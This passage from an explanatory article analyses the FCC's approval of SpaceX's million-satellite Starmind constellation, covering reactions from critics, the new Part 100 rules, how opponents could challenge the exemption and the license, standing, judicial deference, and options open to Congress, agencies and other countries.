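Earthjustice senior attorney Jan Hasselman said the FCC had "ignored the law so blatantly" and tried to hide it with a "holiday filing", according to Common Dreams. The accusation that the FCC ignored the law goes too far, since the agency was applying a rule its commissioners had adopted eight weeks earlier. It is fair to question whether that rule is lawful, and the approval gives opponents a specific license to challenge. Tim Whitehouse, the director of Public Employees for Environmental Responsibility, called the decision "reckless", a word he had also used in July.

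Other critics were more concerned about who gets to decide. Gregory Radisic, a lawyer who teaches at Bond University in Australia, told Newsweek that countries should not make decisions with global consequences "through domestic licensing alone". Satellite operators in every country will have to steer around Starmind. Under the Outer Space Treaty, the United States is responsible for SpaceX's activities in space and must show "due regard" for other countries' interests. Radisic wants the International Telecommunication Union, which coordinates radio frequencies worldwide, and the UN's committee on outer space to take part. Involving them would suit the problem better than national licensing alone, but neither body can stop the FCC from granting a license.

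Of SpaceX's competitors, Amazon had the most to lose from the order, because the FCC rejected its petition. Inquisitr, citing Reuters, reported that Amazon's satellite business and others had argued that SpaceX was unlikely to launch every satellite and that finishing the project could take centuries. At Starlink's average pace since 2019, launching a million satellites would take more than 600 years. The argument depends on Starship not speeding up launches. It also weakens Amazon's warning about a "wall of satellites", because a fleet built over centuries would not form much of a barrier.

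Other companies planning orbital data centers had reason to welcome the decision, because it showed that the FCC would approve such systems without an environmental review. Carr mentioned these companies in his announcement, saying that "SpaceX and the many competitors" were "meeting the moment".

### What changes for later applications

The next applicants will also benefit from the Space Modernization Order, which created Part 100 in July. The order sets fixed criteria for the public interest, and the FCC says it will divide applications into modules so that staff can process them more efficiently.

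The order also rewrites the rules on surety bonds and processing rounds. SpaceX had asked for waivers of both, so future companies may get some of the same relief without asking.

Of the four subjects Carr listed for the public-interest review, debris is likely to be the main obstacle for an orbital data center. An American company that communicates mainly by laser should have little trouble over radio interference, spectrum use or foreign ownership. An opponent worried about light or air pollution would first have to persuade the FCC that the case was exceptional. A fleet's size might be enough, but FCC staff have just approved the largest one ever proposed, and later applicants can point out that theirs are smaller.

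Part 100 does improve safety in one respect, by requiring operators to share data on where their satellites are and where they are going. The FCC also asked for comments on further changes, including new debris rules, how companies modify their licenses, and whether operators can expect to renew a license and replace old satellites. Rules on renewal and replacement could be important for data centers, whose owners would have to replace the whole fleet every few years. The rules on modifications could affect SpaceX when it returns to the FCC about its graveyard orbits.

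Starcloud, Blue Origin and Cowboy Space all applied before the commissioners adopted the order. The FCC's transition arrangements determine whether it judges their applications under the old rules or the new ones. Neither these three companies nor Orbital had licenses for their fleets when the FCC approved Starmind. NASA told the FCC in April that Blue Origin's application had no debris plan, so Blue Origin may have the most work to do.

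Google's testing is further along than its licensing. Inquisitr reported that Google launched an AI server satellite for Project Suncatcher in October, and that Blue Origin will carry out the project's first dedicated heavy-lift launch in 2029. If Google later seeks approval for a full constellation, it will apply under Part 100, with Starmind as the precedent.

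## How the FCC's decisions can be challenged

Opponents can challenge two FCC decisions. The September rule exempts all satellites from NEPA, and the November license covers only Starmind. SpaceX would keep its license if opponents overturned only the rule, and the next applicant would still be exempt from review if they overturned only the license.

### Procedures and deadlines

| | September rule | Starmind license |
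|---|---|---|
| Who decided | The commissioners | The Space Bureau's staff |
| Next step | A federal appeals court | A request to the commissioners |
| Deadline | 60 days after publication in the Federal Register | December 28, 2026 |
| Court | The D.C. Circuit or the challenger's home circuit | The D.C. Circuit, after the commissioners rule |

Opponents of the rule can go straight to court because the commissioners adopted it themselves. They have 60 days to sue after the rule is published in the Federal Register, the government's official journal. If it were published in October, the deadline would fall between November 30 and December 30. Only those who took part in the rulemaking can sue. They include DarkSky, PEER and the American Astronomical Society.

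The choice of court could matter because the D.C. Circuit's August ruling on the Mozambique gas project does not bind the Ninth Circuit. DarkSky could file there because it has its headquarters in Tucson. A group that misses the deadline can still challenge the substance of the rule in an appeal over a license, as the D.C. Circuit allowed in *Functional Music v. FCC* in 1958.

The publication date also affects the license. Under the FCC's draft, the satellite exemption takes effect 30 days after publication. If the FCC published it after October 26, it was not yet in force when the Space Bureau approved Starmind. The FCC could reply that it was only applying the law Congress passed in 2023.

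Opponents of the license must first ask the commissioners to review it, because the Communications Act does not let them take a staff decision directly to court. They have 30 days from the decision's release, but the last day is Christmas, so the deadline moves to Monday, December 28. They cannot raise points that the staff had no chance to consider, and anyone who did not take part earlier must explain why. DarkSky and the astronomers objected in time, and PEER made its legal arguments in March. SpaceX can keep using the license in the meantime unless the commissioners suspend it.

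If the commissioners uphold the license, opponents have 30 days to appeal to the D.C. Circuit. But the commissioners have no deadline, so they could delay a lawsuit by not ruling. A dispute over a television license may show what opponents can do about such a delay. FCC staff threw out an advocacy group's challenge to Fox's Philadelphia station, and the group is asking the D.C. Circuit to make the commissioners review the decision. The group accused the FCC of following a road map for avoiding the courts (Law360, *FCC Evading Courts With 'Gamesmanship,' DC Circ. Told*). In October the court ordered the agency to respond (Law360, *DC Circ. Tells FCC To Respond In Fox Philly License Case*), and the FCC then asked the judges to reject the group's request (Law360, *FCC Denies It's Foot-Dragging Review Of Philly TV License*). The order to respond does not mean the court agrees with the group,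 and judges usually give agencies many months before they call a delay unreasonable.

### What opponents had done by early December

Pultarova reported on December 7 that people in the US and abroad were looking for ways to overturn the license. A day later, TechSpot's *SpaceX's million-satellite project faces warnings of orbital chaos and potential legal challenges* (2026) still described legal action as a possibility. It cited Robin Frank, a former NASA lawyer, who saw little chance that the commissioners would reverse their staff under the current administration. Frank said opponents could also ask a federal court to step in before the damage became irreversible.

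Earthjustice threatened in July to sue and is the most likely to do so. After the approval, it accused the FCC of failing to consider the environmental effects, according to a Washington Post story quoted in *FCC Approves One Million Musk Satellites* (Grossman, 2026). In August, Earthjustice, DarkSky, PEER and two other groups had already asked the FCC to reverse its approval of Reflect Orbital's mirror. If the commissioners rule on that request first, the mirror case could reach the D.C. Circuit before Starmind does.

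### Who can sue

A federal court will hear a case only from someone with standing. The challenger has to show an actual or imminent injury that the decision caused and that a ruling could remedy. In a NEPA case, the injury also has to be one the law is meant to prevent, which excludes purely commercial losses.

Viasat's appeal over Starlink failed in 2022 because the D.C. Circuit found the company's fear of debris too speculative and its other losses economic. The court therefore did not rule on any of the environmental evidence. Viasat says in *A call for space safety for all* that it submitted hundreds of pages of argument and more than 1,500 pages of studies and other exhibits.

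The collision risk that Viasat feared would be less speculative with Starmind. Hugh Lewis estimates that the full fleet would hit a large piece of debris every 106 days on average, TechSpot reports. But a rival company that lost a satellite would still suffer mainly a financial injury.

Competitors do not need to show an environmental injury if they sue over the FCC's licensing rules instead. Amazon, for example, could argue that the FCC should have considered SpaceX's application alongside its rivals' or required a bond. Such claims are not easy to win either. DISH Network, a satellite television company, argued that the FCC had not properly considered interference from Starlink and lost in 2024, according to Reuters' *US court rejects challenges to FCC approval of SpaceX satellites* (2024).

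Astronomers and DarkSky's members have a much stronger claim to standing to sue. In the same 2024 ruling, the D.C. Circuit accepted an astronomy professor's statement about light pollution, and a similar statement should be enough in a challenge to a much larger fleet. A group has to identify a particular member who would be harmed, such as an astronomer who relies on the Rubin Observatory's twilight images.

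Other injuries are harder to prove. Even if every satellite in the full fleet dropped one small lethal fragment when it came down, any one person's risk would be about 1 in 6 billion a year.

The best precedent for a challenge based on ozone damage is *NRDC v. EPA*, a 2006 case about a pesticide that destroys ozone. The D.C. Circuit accepted the Natural Resources Defense Council's standing because the evidence suggested that two to four of its nearly 500,000 members would develop skin cancer as a result of the government's decision. To rely on that case, opponents would need a similar estimate for satellites burning up in the atmosphere, but existing models are too uncertain to provide one.

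States would have to show an injury of their own, because they generally cannot sue the federal government just to protect their residents. A state whose public university runs telescopes, such as Hawaii or Arizona, could show such an injury. The 15 states that commented on the FCC's rule can also challenge it, though much of their concern was about wireless networks on the ground.

The D.C. Circuit's *Friends of the Earth U.S. v. Export-Import Bank of the United States* (2026), the Mozambique case, may give environmental groups another basis for standing. According to the Climate Litigation Database, the judges found that the groups could probably sue over the government's failure to provide environmental information. DarkSky and PEER could argue that the FCC also failed to provide such information. But standing was not enough for the Mozambique groups, because the judges thought they would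 probably lose on whether NEPA applied.

### Is the harm soon enough?

SpaceX does not have to launch its first satellite until November 2033, according to *FCC Approves SpaceX to Launch 1 Million Orbital Data Centers* (Neenan, 2026). The government could therefore argue that any harm is years away and may never happen. Amazon's claim that SpaceX is unlikely to build the fleet would support that argument.

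Opponents can point to SpaceX's own plans. The company first spoke of launching in 2028, and Elon Musk now hopes for the third quarter of 2027. One satellite would do little harm, but under the license SpaceX must deploy 100,000 by November 2035 to keep its permission for the rest.

NEPA's purpose also helps the astronomers' case, because the law is meant to make agencies study the effects of a decision before committing to it. The Supreme Court wrote in *Ohio Forestry Association v. Sierra Club* in 1998 that someone injured by a failure to follow NEPA can complain when it happens, because the claim "can never get riper". The short deadlines are another reason to hear the case now, since astronomers would miss their chance to appeal the license if they had to wait until the satellites were in orbit.

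Persuading a court to suspend the license during the case would be much harder. Opponents would have to show that they were likely to win and that they would suffer serious, irreversible harm without a suspension. In July 2021 the D.C. Circuit refused to stop Starlink launches during Viasat's appeal, even though launches were already taking place regularly, but it agreed to speed up the case.

Without a suspension, SpaceX might start launching before a ruling. The dark-sky association's case took about 19 months from the FCC's decision to the court's. If the commissioners spent six months on a request for review and the court ruled 19 months later, the ruling would come in early 2029.

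### How much judges would defer to the FCC

Opponents of an FCC decision can draw some of their best arguments from *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo* (2024). In that case, the Supreme Court ended *Chevron* deference, a 40-year-old doctrine under which courts accepted an agency's reasonable reading of an ambiguous law. Judges must now decide for themselves what a law means, though they can still consider the agency's view, especially if the agency has held it consistently since the law was passed.

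The FCC's view of NEPA carries little weight by that standard. The agency proposed this view two years after Congress changed the law, and in the Starlink cases it had assumed that NEPA did apply. NEPA also applies across the federal government, so the FCC has no special expertise in interpreting it. Courts often refused to defer to a single agency's reading of NEPA even before *Loper Bright*.

But deference has not disappeared, and the FCC would get different amounts of it on different questions:

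| Question | How a court would probably treat it |
|---|---|
| Are the effects "entirely outside" US jurisdiction? | Judges decide what the words mean |
| Is the FCC's control over a fleet "substantial"? | Some deference, because the law refers to what the agency "determines" |
| Might the satellites do significant harm? | The FCC needs a reasonable explanation |
| Which effects should a study cover, and in how much detail? | Broad deference under *Seven County* |

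Opponents therefore have their best chance against the location argument, but they would also have to defeat the argument that the FCC lacks control, which the FCC's draft calls an "independent and alternative basis" for the exemption. They may have less trouble with the funding argument, because the draft applies it only to "certain" space operations and gives the manufacture of medicines as an example.

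*Massey*, the 1993 ruling that applied NEPA in Antarctica, is also risky for opponents to rely on. Morgan Lewis points out that the judges mentioned outer space, along with Antarctica and the high seas, as places beyond any one country's jurisdiction. That description once helped opponents, because it meant applying US law there would not conflict with another country's, but under the 2023 exclusion it helps the FCC, at least for effects that stay in orbit.

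If challengers defeated the exemption, the license would be hard to defend. Courts judge an agency's decision by the reasons it gave at the time, so the FCC's lawyers could not argue for the first time in court that a million satellites would do little harm. The FCC itself would have to make that finding and support it with evidence.

Opponents also have an argument that does not depend on NEPA. The Supreme Court held in *FCC v. Fox Television Stations* (2009) that an agency that changes its position must acknowledge the change and give good reasons for it. In November the FCC said that effects on astronomy were outside its jurisdiction, although it had put brightness conditions on Starlink in 2022. A court could ask for a better explanation of that change even if it agreed that satellites need no environmental study.

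### What a win would bring

A court win for opponents would usually lead to more study, not a permanent ban. If a court struck down the exemption, the FCC would go back to its old exclusion, and opponents would still have to persuade the agency to require an environmental assessment of Starmind. Congress limits an assessment to one year and a full impact statement to two. After the review, the FCC could approve the same fleet again.

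A court would also have to decide whether to cancel the license or leave it in force while the FCC corrected its mistake. Judges consider how serious the mistake was and how much disruption canceling would cause. *Seven County* makes cancellation less likely, because the Supreme Court wrote that a flawed study may not justify canceling an approval unless the agency might reject the project after a better study. But the FCC did no study for Starmind, which is a more serious failure than leaving something out of one. Canceling the license would cause much less disruption while SpaceX had few or no satellites in orbit.

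Even a temporary win could change the project. SpaceX might accept brightness limits or a smaller first stage of deployment to get its license back sooner, and investors might be less willing to fund a fleet whose license was in doubt. The joint review of all the fleets would still be unlikely.

### Congress, the FAA and endangered species

Congress could cancel the September rule under the Congressional Review Act, which lets it reject new regulations by majority vote in both houses, but Trump would probably veto the resolution. The FCC's draft classifies the rule as "non-major", but Congress can reject such rules too. Because the FCC adopted the rule late in the year, the new Congress in January 2027 would probably get a fresh period to act. Canceling the rule would also undo its changes for wireless networks and prevent the FCC from adopting substantially the same rule again. Congress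 cannot use this procedure against the Starmind license, which applies to only one company. Congress could also pass an ordinary law giving the FCC or another agency clear authority over satellite brightness and pollution.

Opponents will have repeated chances to object at the FAA, because SpaceX will need the agency's approval for far more launches as its fleet grows. SpaceX told the FCC in its *Consolidated Opposition* (2026) that the roles of the FAA, NASA and the military made another review redundant. Opponents can use that argument to press the FAA for a thorough review.

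Challengers should not expect too much from the FAA. In September 2025, a federal judge upheld its review of Starship launches from Texas in a case brought by the American Bird Conservancy and other groups. The FAA's payload review also generally excludes satellites that the FCC regulates, so it is poorly suited to objections about satellite brightness. Pirate Wires notes that the FAA has proposed waiving some of its environmental requirements.

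The Endangered Species Act could be more powerful than NEPA, because it can stop an agency from approving a project that threatens a protected species' survival. The FCC's draft acknowledges that its duty to consult wildlife agencies does not depend on whether an action is a "major Federal action", so the September exemption does not remove that duty. But the consultation regulations cover activities "in the United States or upon the high seas", and the FCC could argue that satellites are in neither. Opponents would also need evidence of harm to a particular species, and there is still little research on how satellites' light affects animals.

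### Objections from other countries

Other governments cannot cancel an FCC license, but they can make the network harder to operate. SpaceX needs ground stations, and each country decides which ones may operate on its territory. According to TechSpot, Frank said host countries could require a separate license for every satellite that connects to one of their stations. This may affect Starmind less than most networks, because its satellites will normally send their data by laser through Starlink, and SpaceX could bring the data down in the United States. A country that wanted more influence could attach conditions to Starlink's access to its market, but it might lose a service its people use.

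Governments can also request formal talks under Article IX of the Outer Space Treaty if they think another country's plans could interfere harmfully with their activities in space. Filippo Marchetti, who teaches international law at the University of Westminster, mentioned this option to Newsweek. He accepted that the United States decides the license's terms, but said that "the night sky is not" a domestic matter. A country with satellites near Starmind's orbits would have a clear reason to request talks, but it is less certain that ground-based telescopes count as activities in space.

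The treaty requires consultation but not agreement, and it gives no court the power to settle disputes. Its ban on "harmful contamination" is also hard to apply to alumina in the atmosphere, because the part about the Earth's environment refers to "extraterrestrial matter", and the satellites' metal comes from the Earth.

A country could claim compensation for an accident under the 1972 Liability Convention, but not for a brighter night sky. The United States would have to pay for injuries or property damage on the ground even if no one was at fault, while a claim for a collision in orbit would require proof of fault. When a Soviet satellite scattered radioactive debris over Canada in 1978, Canada asked for about C$6 million and received C$3 million.
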